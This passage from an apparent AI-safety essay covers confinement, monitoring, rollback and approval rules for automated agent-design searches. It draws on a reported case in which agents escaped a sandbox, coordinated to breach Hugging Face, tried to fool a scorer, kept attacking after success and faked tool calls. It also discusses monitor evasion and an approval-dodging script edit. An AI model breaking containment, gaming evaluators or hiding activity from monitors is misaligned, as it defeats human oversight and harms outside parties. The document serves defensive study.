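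Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI learned only on 20 July, about a week after the breach, that its own agents were responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) treats this delay as a main finding. An alert about activity inside OpenAI's infrastructure led to the discovery.

Only one agent had to find a way out, because the others could read about it on the message board. A design search also gives its agents many chances. If it tests 60 candidates on 500 runs each, as HarnessFlow did for each candidate, and every run has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance of at least one escape is

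1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 95%

### When the scorer becomes a reason to escape

METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

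Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the program. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check whether an agent had used the intended weakness. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how the check worked, so that they could fool it.

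OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the attack did not improve the agents' scores, because they could have submitted the flags they already had.

The agents' motive is not completely settled, because OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions, and METR relied heavily on AI tools, which it says are often unreliable, to read the transcripts. But OpenAI also found that many agents continued the attack days after obtaining the correct flag, which fits METR's explanation better.

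This complicates the advice to hide tests and protect scorers. If an agent's success depends on an evaluator it cannot see, the evaluator can give it a reason to break out. Explaining the scoring rules would not have solved the problem in July. If OpenAI had told the agents that the scorer didn't check their methods, they could have cheated immediately. If the scorer had checked, telling them so would have changed nothing, because they already believed it did.

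Giving agents an acceptable way to stop would probably do more. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward models for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

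A design search can create an impossible task even if its benchmark contains none, because a proposer that must keep raising the score has no legitimate way to do so once the real improvements run out. It should be able to report that it found no improvement without penalty. Wahi's deliberately impossible test cases carry little risk in a short contract review, but they need care here because they could encourage an agent with a terminal and a large budget to start probing its sandbox.

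### Escapes through misconfigured environments

Agents can also escape when people misconfigure their environment. In September 2026, a model in an OpenAI training run used a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. A new monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reported. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October, according to The Tribune.

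Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached real organizations during misconfigured evaluations. It found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026). That finding matters for judging the models, but a confinement case still has to cover these incidents, because a model that attacks a real company it thinks is part of an exercise can do the same damage as one that knows the company is real.

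### The new controls and their costs

OpenAI now assumes that any single barrier may fail. It bars high-risk runs from accessing the live internet, either directly or through another service. When a task requires web content, the run can read it only through a controlled cache. High-risk code must run in a virtual machine, which separates it from the host computer. Two independent layers of network controls, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster, restrict what the code can reach.

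OpenAI is also building tools that use its own models to attack these barriers regularly, and it aims to do so continuously. Regular attacks are useful because a routine configuration change can open a new gap after the last test.

A harness search can copy much of this by saving the packages and documentation it needs in advance and then running offline. Its own archive is still a shared service, however. In Meta-Harness, the proposer reads the traces of earlier candidates, so a candidate that found a way out could pass the method on through its traces. Similarly, at OpenAI on 19 July, agents running a different model regained administrator access to the package server using material that earlier agents had left in its storage. Protected code should therefore write the traces, and if a run raises an alert, someone should check its traces before the proposer sees them.

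The other half of OpenAI's response is monitoring, which *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, every use with tools must be monitored. The system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If staff can't establish within the next 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

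According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI is moving toward checks no more than 30 minutes apart for its frontier training runs. If each of the three stages took the full 30 minutes, a run could continue for 90 minutes after an escape, even if the monitor worked. That would have been fast enough in July, but a Meta-Harness run takes only a few hours. A search could pause automatically at every serious alert and wait for a person, since stopping an experiment usually does little harm.

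OpenAI estimates that monitoring a workload adds roughly 20% to its inference compute, although the figure varies substantially between workloads. At that rate, evaluating one HarnessFlow candidate would cost about $60 instead of $50. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that such costs will make it harder for new companies to build frontier models.

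The delays may have hurt OpenAI more. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, and some Astra work waited longer for environments that met the new standard. A small team searching over prompts for a model without tools could reasonably skip most of these precautions.

### What a replay can prove

Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, describes a talk in which the physicist Barak Shoshany said the July incident showed that containment and monitoring are "disproven". Henry replies that OpenAI was not running its monitors of models' written reasoning on those evaluations. This is a good defense of monitoring but not of containment, because OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox before the agents got out.

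OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors running. The monitors sent staff an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given staff enough time to intervene.

The replay shows that the monitors can recognize this incident. It is much weaker evidence that they would catch the next one, because OpenAI had specifically improved its ability to detect the kinds of behavior involved while investigating the incident. The replay is therefore like a candidate's score on the tasks used to develop it. A fairer test would use kinds of escape that the people building the monitors had never seen. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists simulated attacks and red-teaming alongside recorded incidents, and the first two could provide such a test.

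A recording also doesn't show how live agents would react to the monitor. They might hide their activity, or respond differently when someone interrupts them. Rerunning the agents would show these reactions, but the agents might not attempt the same escape. OpenAI acknowledged that problem when it reran a small set of earlier failures to test safeguards for its long-running model.

The transcript may be unreliable. METR found that agents had faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All of these cases were small in scale, but METR could not rule out having missed more sophisticated attempts. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the monitors use a different record from the one METR received. A monitor should therefore compare the transcript with network logs kept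 where the agent cannot edit them. The investigative agents in OpenAI's new system can examine system records as well as transcripts.

The replay also does not test what people do after an alert. In June, staff received a warning, traced it to the right evaluation and allowed the run to continue. A surprise drill with a planted escape would test their response as well as the software.

The September case is better evidence on both points, because the escape was real and people responded quickly. But it is only one case, and even if it were a fair sample of future escapes, catching one out of one is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a monitor that catches only 5% of escapes. Outside evidence is also limited, since METR's investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards or OpenAI's planned fixes.

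### When the search produces a stronger proposer

The main defeater for confinement is that a team tests its barriers against the current proposer, but the search may produce a stronger one. In the NanoGPT case, earlier models stopped trying to post to GitHub when the sandbox blocked them, but the more persistent model found a way through. Tests with the earlier models would have made the sandbox look secure.

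Model size is a poor guide to when the evidence no longer holds. The research model behind most of the July attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents. In ExploitGym, OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the message board.

A harness search can change how persistent an agent is without changing the model. For example, the shorter prompts that helped AIDE²'s final agent would also leave an agent with more budget to look for gaps in its sandbox. A harness edit could also remove instructions that keep the model within bounds. After the July incident, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could reduce models' tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. A search that can edit the prompts could remove most of that protection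 in one accepted change, so the barriers have to hold without it.

The table lists when a team should renew its evidence. The last two rows follow thresholds that OpenAI uses, and the others adapt lessons from these incidents to a design search.

| Change | Evidence the team needs before continuing |
|---|---|
| A new tool, credential, network route or shared service | A map of everything the sandbox can reach, including through other services, and an attack on the new route |
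| A new proposer model, or further training of the current one | An attack on the sandbox by the new model with its largest permitted budget, and a test of the monitor on planted escapes |
| A harness that makes the proposer better at long tasks or hacking by more than a set margin | The same attack and monitor test, using the new harness |
| A model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Monitoring of all training and evaluation with tools, and a drill showing that staff meet the pause deadline |
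| A model that may have reached OpenAI's Critical level for hacking ability | The strictest isolation, and monitoring of every use with tools |

The margin in the third row should be measured from the last harness the team attacked, not the incumbent, so that small improvements can't add up unnoticed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model. The same should apply to candidates that a design search has not yet accepted.

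The planted escapes also need to be updated. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A proposer that recognizes a planted escape as a test might leave it alone and later use a real one.

Testing a new proposer also requires running it, possibly before anyone knows what it can do. The July agents escaped during an evaluation of their hacking ability. A team should therefore run the first tests in an environment built to contain a more capable model than the team expects, with no network access and no services shared with other work.

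A team searching over harnesses for a small model can first have a much stronger model attack the sandbox. If the stronger model fails after a serious attempt, the proposer has some margin to improve before it could break out. A laboratory whose proposer is already the most capable model available can't test for that margin in advance.

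## What rollback can and cannot restore

A faulty design can pass the gate even when the search is well confined, and the team must then undo it. Researchers have worked on this problem for decades. Ren and colleagues recount that in the 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm backtracked through a system's changes to itself and undid those that had not led to faster reward. Restoring an old file is usually easy, but a bad edit can change much more than the file.

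Suppose a company uses a coding agent whose harness asks a person to approve risky commands. A search accepts an edit that tells the agent to group its commands into a script and ask for approval once. The agent waits less often, so it finishes more tasks. But the approval request shows only the command that starts the script, so people approve scripts without knowing that some delete files. The gate does not detect the fault because each of its safety trials involves a single command. A week later, a customer reports that her files are missing.

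"Rollback" could mean any of four things here:

| Kind of rollback | In this example | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring code or weights | Copying the old harness back into place | Everything the agent saved or did during the week |
| Restoring memory and data | Removing the agent's saved notes that recommend scripts | Later designs with the same instruction |
| Removing descendants | Withdrawing every design that built on the edit or copied from it | Deleted files, published code and other outside effects |
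| Undoing effects in the world | Recovering the customer's files | Anything nobody can take back, such as a leaked password |

A team that can do one of these may be unable to do the others, so its safety case needs separate evidence for each.

### How far a fault spreads before anyone finds it

The number of generations that build on a fault depends on how fast the search accepts designs and how long the fault goes unnoticed:

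generations built on the fault = rate of acceptance × delay in detection

AIDE² accepted seven changes in eight days. At that rate, a week's delay before rollback means about six later designs (7/8 × 7) are built on the faulty one. The table gives the number for other rates and delays.

| Rate of acceptance | 90-minute delay | One-day delay | One-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a week | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
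| Seven in eight days | 0.05 | 0.9 | 6 |
| One an hour | 1.5 | 24 | 168 |

OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, while its newer monitoring schedule implies a delay of up to 90 minutes. At AIDE²'s rate, that improvement would reduce the expected number of later designs from six per incident to about one for every 18 incidents. The delay has to include the time to stop the search, since the search can keep building on a design after somebody reports a problem.

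A team can also use the formula to limit how often it accepts new designs. If it expects detection to take a week and wants no more than two generations built on an undetected fault, it can accept at most one design every three and a half days.

Rare faults get buried deepest. Let the agent do *u* tasks a day, let the fault cause harm in a share *p* of them, and let *c* be the chance that a monitor notices each harmful act. The expected delay in days is then

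1 / (*upc*)

If a system performs 1,000 tasks a day and causes harm in 1 of every 10,000, a monitor that notices half of the harmful acts (*c* = 0.5) will take an expected 20 days to detect the fault. At AIDE²'s rate, the search would build 17 or 18 generations on the faulty design in that time. The expected number of harmful acts up to detection is only 1/*c*, or two, however rare the fault is. A rare fault may therefore leave the team with little outside damage to repair but many generations to check.

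Rolling back also discards later improvements. In the example, restoring the old harness removes six edits that may be good. The team could reapply them one at a time, but each result would be a new design that needs its own safety test. Under the shrinking error budget described earlier, those tests, numbers 8 to 13, would need about 490,000 clean trials in total, or $49,000 at ten cents each. Reapplying all six edits at once and testing only the result would take about 77,000 trials, but a failure would not show which edit caused it. Either way, the team would first have to add trials with scripts, because the existing test missed this fault.

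### Tracing every branch that borrowed from the fault

Many searches keep an archive of designs and choose what to edit next from several of them. A fault can therefore survive outside the lineage of the incumbent. Suppose the faulty design is F, and four later designs go into the archive:

- G is an edit of F and keeps the instruction to use scripts.
- H is an edit of an older, clean design, but the proposer had read F's code and copied the instruction from it.
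- J is an edit of H.
- K is an edit of another clean design and does not use scripts. It has the highest score, so it is the incumbent.

A team that checks only K and its ancestors will find nothing wrong. But a search that picks from its five best candidates, as HarnessFlow does, could edit J next and bring the fault back. Deleting F and its direct edits would not prevent this, because neither H nor J descends from F in the usual sense.

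To find all of these designs, the team has to trace copying as well as editing:

1. Mark the faulty design.
2. Mark every design that the proposer made by editing a marked one.
3. Mark every design that the proposer wrote after reading a marked design's code, traces or notes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they add nothing new.
5. Stop the search from using any marked design until it passes a test for this particular fault.

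Step 3 will mark more designs than necessary. Meta-Harness's proposer can read dozens of files per iteration, so one bad candidate could lead step 3 to mark almost every later one. That is acceptable if the test in step 5 takes little time and compute. In the example, the test could give the agent a task that invites it to delete files through a script, then check what the approval request showed. Clean tasks that don't target the fault are a poor substitute. The harmful instruction that Roesner and Kohno induced in Hyperagents survived further evolution on such tasks, but disappeared when the tasks penalized it. It had appeared by the third generation in one run and by the second in another, early enough for most designs in a long search to inherit it.

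Rollback depends on records that the team made before anything went wrong. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive records each agent's parent and the alternative branches. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* recommends also recording sources, permissions, reviewed versions and dependencies, so that a team can quarantine known descendants. Protected code should also log which files the proposer opens, since the proposer's account of what influenced it may be incomplete.

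A fault that raises the score also affects which designs the search rejects. Some candidates will have lost to F or its descendants but would have beaten the clean incumbent. A team that restores the older design should compare it with the clean candidates from that week before discarding them.

### Skills that outlive their source

Many agents save what they learn as skills, which are short instructions added to the prompt for later tasks. If a bad skill is in the prompt when the agent writes new skills, the new ones can repeat its mistake. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether deleting the bad skills afterwards solves the problem. Their agent worked on 50 TerminalBench-2 tasks over five rounds and kept every skill it wrote. Its success rate rose from 48% with 35 skills to 62.3% with 105 in the third round, then fell to 50.0% with 179 in the fifth.

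Shang and colleagues removed eight skills that they had identified as harmful, which recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost. Also removing the skills derived from those eight brought the total recovered to 6.7 points, leaving 5.6 unrecovered. This second step required knowing which skills were derived from the eight, and existing skill libraries don't record which skills were in the prompt when the agent wrote a new one. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in Git, a version-control program, had led to two more skills, for merging and for rebasing. After the original was removed, the agent still failed four of seven Git tasks.

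These figures are imprecise. A gain of 1.7 points is less than one task out of 50, and the 95% confidence interval around each success rate is about 30 points wide. The remaining loss could reflect harmful skills that nobody identified, or it could partly be noise. The Git case is better evidence of the mechanism, though it is only one case.

Shang and colleagues call the damage irreversible, which is too strong. They tried deleting entries from the final pool, but a team that had saved the whole pool after the third round could restore it and expect a success rate of about 62% again. The team would lose the 74 skills added since then and might also bring back the source of the trouble, because the faulty Git skill dates from the third round. Rollback works best if the team can tell when the fault arrived and has a snapshot from before then.

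*SkillJack* (2026) found that faults the researchers planted also persisted. Skills derived from corrupted records led to policy violations on 10 of 25 tasks, and still did on 8 of them after the researchers deleted the records. A difference of two tasks is too small to show that deletion helped.

Checking skills before they enter the prompt avoids some of this cleanup. When Shang and colleagues added such a check, the pool held 37 skills and the success rate reached 72% on the tasks those skills came from. On 200 tasks from another benchmark, the smaller pool also did slightly better, at 69.0% compared with 65.5%.

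### Memory, training data and copied weights

In the running example, the old harness allowed the agent to write scripts but never suggested it. If the agent saved a note during the week saying that scripts save time, it will read that note after the team restores the harness, and the customer's files will be in danger again. *Physical AI* (2026) describes the same problem in robots, which can retain stale memory or outdated safety assumptions after a restart.

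Restoring the memory from a week earlier would remove the note, along with everything useful the agent learned that week. The team could instead quarantine what the agent wrote and keep what came directly from users, such as a customer's request never to touch a certain folder. They can do this only if the memory records the source of each entry.

A fault in an agent's checks on its own work is harder to clean up, because it affects the records the team would use to assess the damage. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from SEAR, the study of robot-programming agents mentioned earlier. In one run, an agent saved a faulty check for whether an attempt had succeeded. Of the 699 later attempts that the check counted as successes, 91% were failures. The run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, while two similar runs without the check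 ended at 15.5% and 23.6%. Three runs are too few to attribute the whole difference to the check. Deleting the check would not have corrected the records, which listed more than 600 failures as successes. Luo and colleagues recommend saving the evaluator's version with the data it labeled, so that the team can find the affected labels.

Training can carry a fault into the model's weights. If the company trains its model on that week's successful transcripts, the model may learn to use scripts without any instruction in the prompt or memory. The team then has to restore the weights from before that training and trace any other model that learned from the same transcripts. OpenAI's training guidelines include a similar rule about finding every later use of a misaligned model.

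Developers also merge models by averaging their weights. If *a* is a clean model, *b* is a faulty one and *λ* is the share given to *b*, the merged model is

*w* = (1 − *λ*)*a* + *λb*

Deleting the file that contains *b* does not change the merged weights *w*. If the team still has *a*, it can go back to using *a*. If it has only *w* and *b*, it can calculate *a* = (*w* − *λb*)/(1 − *λ*), provided nobody has trained the merged model since. Faulty weights are therefore worth quarantining rather than destroying. Once people outside the company have downloaded the weights, the team can ask them to stop using their copies but can't delete those copies.

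### Effects outside the system

Luo and colleagues point out that even a complete rollback restores only computational state. If a robot crushes an object while practicing, going back to its old software does not repair the object. A coding agent can also do damage that rollback cannot undo, for example by deleting a file with no backup or publishing a password.

The restored agent can also cause new damage. Suppose the agent rents ten servers, and minutes later the team restores its state from an hour earlier. The agent now has no record of the rental, so it rents ten more. *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that the provider may not catch the duplicate, because an agent tends to produce a slightly different request the second time and the provider treats it as new. Restoring old state can also revive an approval the agent has already used or a permission someone has since revoked.

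The usual precaution is to keep a log of the agent's outside actions and never roll that log back. If the restored agent tries to rent servers it had already rented before the rollback, the harness finds the earlier rental in the log and returns its result instead of sending another request. The agent may word the request differently the second time, so the harness has to match requests by what they do. Permissions and approvals should come from a current record outside the restored state, and the team should cancel any actions still waiting to run.

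A delay can make some actions reversible. If the harness moves "deleted" files to a holding area for ten days, the company in the example can recover everything it lost. With a three-day hold, about four-sevenths of the files deleted during the week are already gone. The hold must therefore last longer than it takes to detect a fault. A team can hold a payment for an hour or an email for a few minutes, but rarely for a week, and no delay helps with a secret that has already leaked.

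### When the old version is no longer safe

By the time the team needs to roll back, the old version may be dangerous or useless. Suppose one of the six later edits closed a gap that let the agent take instructions from web pages. Restoring the old harness removes the instruction to use scripts but reopens that gap. The old harness may also be unable to read the current memory files, or it may call a model that its provider has withdrawn.

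The old harness in the example seemed safe only because the agent rarely used scripts, and anything that encourages scripts could expose the same weakness in the approval request. Showing the full script before asking for approval would fix that weakness. The best version to use would probably be the old harness with that fix and with the gap for web pages closed. But nobody has tested that combination, so the team can't rely on the old version's evidence for it.

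Luo and colleagues recommend restoring a compatible bundle of versions instead of one component. For a coding agent, the bundle would include the harness, model, memory format and tools. They also recommend recording the conditions under which each component works, such as the inputs and software it needs. If those conditions still hold, the team can reuse the component. Otherwise, the team can adapt, retest or retire it.

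This answers much of the objection, but only if the team tests the bundle before an emergency. A company could test its fallback against current tools and known attacks every month and replace it when it fails. Going back further is not always safer, because an older version has had more time to become incompatible and lacks more security fixes.

### Handing over to something simpler

Control engineers have another answer, the Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the machine most of the time because it performs better, with a simpler, verified controller as a backup. A small program monitors the machine and switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could not recover.

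Consider a vehicle approaching a wall at speed *v*. The simple controller can only brake, at a rate *b*, and takes time *t* to react. The switching program has to hand over while the distance to the wall is still at least

*vt* + *v*²/(2*b*)

At 2 meters per second, with braking of 1 meter per second squared and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the stopping distance is 2.2 meters. A handover at 1 meter would be too late even if both controllers worked perfectly.

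In a design search, the fallback could be a harness that only reads files and drafts changes for a person to apply. People could write it separately from the search, so it would not contain faults passed down from earlier designs. Because the harness would be ordinary code, a team could verify that it gives the model no command for deleting or sending anything, but not the quality of the model's advice. Rolling back to the previous incumbent would instead restore another complex design that passed the same gate as the faulty one.

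The comparison helps less with timing. The switching program in a vehicle measures speed and distance, and engineers know how the brakes work. Nobody has an equivalent formula for how close an agent is to harm that it can't reverse. A team can switch at definite points, such as just before a deletion or a payment, but there is no such point when an agent slowly fills a code base with bad advice.

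Engineers have extended Simplex to controllers that learn. Luo and colleagues describe the Neural Simplex Architecture, which switches to a baseline controller when a learned controller issues a potentially unsafe command, then retrains the learned controller and returns control to it. Their case studies covered a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. A design search could return control in the same way, but only after the repaired design passes a test for the fault that caused the switch.

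### The minimum requirement

To claim that a search is reversible, a team needs at least these six things:

1. Signed snapshots. The team saves each accepted harness or set of weights with its memory, data, tools and evaluator version. The snapshots and the signing key stay where the search can't write to them, as the Infinity Machine does with its archive. A signature shows only that a snapshot has not changed, so the team also keeps the test results that go with it.
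2. Recorded ancestry. Protected code records which design each candidate came from, what the proposer read, and which skills, data and models came from each design.
3. A tested fallback. At least one version works with current tools and passes current safety tests. A simpler mode with fewer permissions is better if the agent's users can manage with it.
4. Fixed triggers. The team decides in advance which events require a rollback and how far back it goes. After a week of gains, people will be tempted to patch the newest design and keep the other edits.
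5. Rehearsals. The team practices the full recovery and measures how long it takes to stop the search, restore a working agent and find the affected designs.
6. Limits on irreversible actions. A candidate can't send, publish, pay or permanently delete anything before the search accepts it. For a newly accepted design, the limits could continue for as long as faults usually take to detect.

A small team searching over prompts for a model without tools could meet most of the rollback requirements with ordinary version control and an afternoon's work. If the agent has no memory and takes no outside actions, restoring the old prompt and checking the archive are nearly enough to undo a change.

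For larger searches, the rehearsal is the most informative item on the list. The team can plant a harmless edit in a copy of the search, such as an odd phrase in a log message, and let that copy run for several generations. Some later designs should inherit the phrase through editing and others through copying. Staff who don't know where it went then try to find and remove it. If they find all 20 affected designs, and each was an independent test, the team can be 95% confident that the method finds at least 86% of such designs. The search should then run for a few more generations, in case the phrase returns from a saved note that staff missed.

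*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* recommends repeating rollback tests after updates and after a change to the improvement process itself. It also recommends keeping the authority to carry out a recovery outside anything a candidate can modify. The survey cites EvoUndo, a set of tests in which systems try to recover from single harness edits. Success depended on knowing the actual state the edit had left behind and on having a recovery language that could express the repair.

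Little evidence exists yet about recovery over many generations. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covers. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found that there is still little evidence about repairing descendants or about what happens when a repaired system starts changing again. It also notes that one successful path is enough to demonstrate an attack, whereas a recovery has to cover every relevant place where the fault could become active again. A day of good behavior after a team stops the faulty agent is therefore weak evidence that the team has removed the fault.

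## Who approves a change and when the search must stop

The last of the seven premises is about authority, because rollback and confinement depend on somebody deciding to act. After the June alert about ExploitGym, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff let the run continue.

A design search involves the powers to propose a change, accept it, and halt the search. Accepting a change means making a candidate the incumbent or putting a new evaluator into use. Halting means stopping the search until somebody allows it to resume. In any design search, an AI system has the power to propose. The safety case has to show that nothing the search can change has the power to accept or to halt.

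### Why the search should not accept or halt

A search that can edit its acceptance rule can make progress by loosening the rule. The argument about halting is less obvious, because it works even if no agent wants to avoid being stopped. Suppose a company runs 100 searches, and in five of them an accepted edit has accidentally disabled the stop. In the other 95, the stop has a 10% chance each week of ending the search for good. After 20 weeks, the number of those still running is about

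95 × 0.9^20 ≈ 12

The other five are also still running, so the share of running searches that nobody can stop has risen from 5% to about 30%.

A fixed program can safely both approve changes and stop the search if the search can't write to it, and a gate usually does decide which changes to accept. This arrangement is harder to judge when agents also write the evaluator.

### Three machine checks in place of a person

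In Ganesan's Infinity Machine, an evaluator written by an agent normally does nothing until a person approves it. The system also has an autonomous mode, which starts from a research goal in plain text and replaces the person with three checks:

1. Calibration. An agent called the scout picks an open problem and writes a scoring program, along with at least four test cases whose outcomes it knows. Protected code runs the program on these cases. Valid solutions must get their known values, and the program must reject invalid ones or score them no higher than the starting solution.
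2. Adversarial audit. A second agent checks that the problem is still open and that the scout has the current record. It then tries to build invalid solutions that the scoring program will accept. Protected code reruns each attempt, and one success is enough to fail the audit. The scout gets at most three rounds of repairs.
3. Blind re-check. After the search, another agent receives the problem statement and the best solution, but not the scoring program. It writes its own checker, and protected code compares the results.

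The first two checks happen before the search starts, and the third happens before the system reports a result. This mostly respects the separation of powers, because the scout can propose an evaluator but can't install it, and the agents searching for solutions can't change it afterward.

Ganesan ran this mode three times in October 2026. In the first run, the scout chose a problem in error-correcting codes, which was to find as many 16-bit words as possible that stay distinguishable after any two bits are lost. It cited a record of 215 words. The auditor found a public leaderboard with codes of up to 223 words, downloaded the largest and verified it, so the task failed the audit. Without the audit, the search could have rediscovered a public code and reported it as a record. After the repair, the search tied the record of 223. The run cost $9.86, including $1.90 for its two audits.

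The second run was the sorting task described earlier, in which the scout entered the scoring range backwards. If *v* is the number of comparisons, the intended and installed scores were

intended: (186 − *v*)/11, installed: (*v* − 175)/11

The auditor assumed that the scores came from the intended formula and reported 0.545 for the record of 180 comparisons, which actually scored 0.455. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that the two figures disagreed but didn't work out why. The blind re-check could not have helped, because it examines only the highest-scoring solution. If the search had found a network with 179 comparisons, it would have left that network in its archive without reporting it.

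Over the three runs, the auditors built 65 invalid solutions and the scoring programs rejected all of them. That is decent evidence that the programs reject invalid solutions, but not that they rank valid ones correctly. A test checking that 179 scores higher than 180 would have exposed the mistake, and Ganesan plans to add one.

Using several checks catches more faults only if the checks don't all miss the same ones. If three checks each miss a fault 20% of the time and their misses are unrelated, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If they share the assumption that caused the fault, all three could miss it 20% of the time. Agents in separate sandboxes can't copy one another, but they can still misinterpret a number in the same way.

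In the third run, two literature databases limited the number of requests, so neither the scout nor the auditor could finish checking whether the record was current. The system installed the task anyway, relying on a single table of records, and disclosed this in its report. A check that can't finish should count as a failure or go to a person.

This evidence does not clearly favor human approval over machine approval. Ganesan made the same reversal on a chip-design task, though he noticed it and canceled the job before any agent ran. The machine checks approved three evaluators, one of which was wrong, so the 95% confidence interval for their error rate is 1% to 91%. The three runs cost $27.42 in total, so machine approval is cheap, but its reliability is unknown. Machine approval seems acceptable for a sorting problem, where a bad evaluator wastes a few dollars, but not for an evaluator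 that contains the safety tests.

### Sending large gains to a person

When the Infinity Machine edits its own harness, people still decide whether to accept edits that gain more than 0.3. Human review of large gains is a sound idea, but the harness Ganesan was using already scored 0.927 on the search tasks and 1.000 on the held-out tasks, so no edit could gain more than 0.073 or reach the threshold. The seven rewrites that AIDE² accepted gained 0.075 altogether, so a threshold of 0.3 would have sent none of them to a person.

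A better trigger measures the share of remaining failures that an edit removes:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

An edit that raised the score from 0.927 to 0.970 would remove 59% of the failures, which is a large enough gain to warrant review. Each new score should be compared with that of the last design a person reviewed, so that ten small gains count as one large one. The rule would still miss exploits that raise the score only slightly. For example, an edit that removes a permission check and gains half a percentage point would pass without review.

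### How much people can review

Suppose a search produces *c* changes a day, each review takes *m* minutes, and *r* reviewers each spend *h* hours a day on reviews. The reviewers can keep up only if

*cm* ≤ 60*rh*

If a careful review takes 30 minutes and a person can review for four hours a day, each reviewer can handle eight changes a day. Both numbers are guesses, and a long harness edit could easily take longer. A Meta-Harness run tries about 60 candidates, so a team that ran one search a day would need eight reviewers to read them all. AIDE² accepted seven changes in eight days, and reviewing only those would take less than half an hour a day on average.

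The Infinity Machine's main research campaigns give a real example of how much review work one person could face. Agents completed 104 runs in six days, and 39 of them beat the solution they started from. At 30 minutes per run, Ganesan would have needed almost nine hours a day to review every run, or a little over three to review only those 39.

A team also needs spare capacity, because changes arrive unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer who is busy a share *ρ* of the available time, the average wait before a review starts is

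*m* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)

At 80% busy, a change waits two working hours. At 95%, it waits nine and a half.

A team that can't review every change can read a random sample or only the kinds of change most likely to cause harm. The table compares these policies for 60 changes a day. It assumes that a reviewer notices 80% of the unsafe changes they read. It also assumes that a fifth of all changes touch permissions, tools, memory or network access, and that this fifth contains three quarters of the unsafe ones.

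| Policy | Reviews a day | Reviewer hours a day | Unsafe changes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | 60 | 30 | 80% |
| Random sample of 28% | 17 | 8.4 | 22% |
| High-risk kinds only | 12 | 6 | 60% |
| High-risk kinds and 10% of the rest | 17 | 8.4 | 62% |

The random 10% in the last row is the only part of that policy that can show the classification is wrong, even though it seems to add little. AFlow lost most of its refusals through an edit that asked for three answers and picked one, and a reviewer sorting by risk would probably have classified that edit as harmless. If only a quarter of unsafe changes were in the high-risk group, reviewing that group alone would catch 20% of them, fewer than reviewing a random 28% of changes would catch.

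The other option is to slow the search. A team with two reviewers can cap the gate at 12 changes a day, which keeps the reviewers 75% busy. This limit is easier to defend than having them skim 60 changes at eight minutes each and recording that they approved them all.

### Rules for stopping

A team can halt the search at one of three levels, depending on the problem. The mildest halt stops the gate from accepting anything, while proposals and tests continue. A stronger one also stops new proposals. The strongest shuts down all running agents and cuts off their access. The table gives rules that a team could adapt.

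| Trigger | What counts | What stops | What has to happen before a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | A protected file has changed, or a person confirms an auditor's flag | Everything | Rollback, and a search of the archive for copies |
| Diverging scores | Since the last review, the gain on search tasks exceeds the gain on sealed tasks by more than three standard errors | Acceptance | An explanation of the gap and fresh hidden tasks |
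| Safety regression | A design already accepted falls below a fixed minimum | Acceptance, and any use of that design | Rollback, and a new test in the gate that detects the fault |
| Capability threshold | The current proposer beats the original one by a set margin at improving the same starting design | Acceptance and new proposals | New tests of confinement and monitoring |
| Review backlog | The oldest unreviewed change has waited longer than the limit | Acceptance | A cleared backlog |

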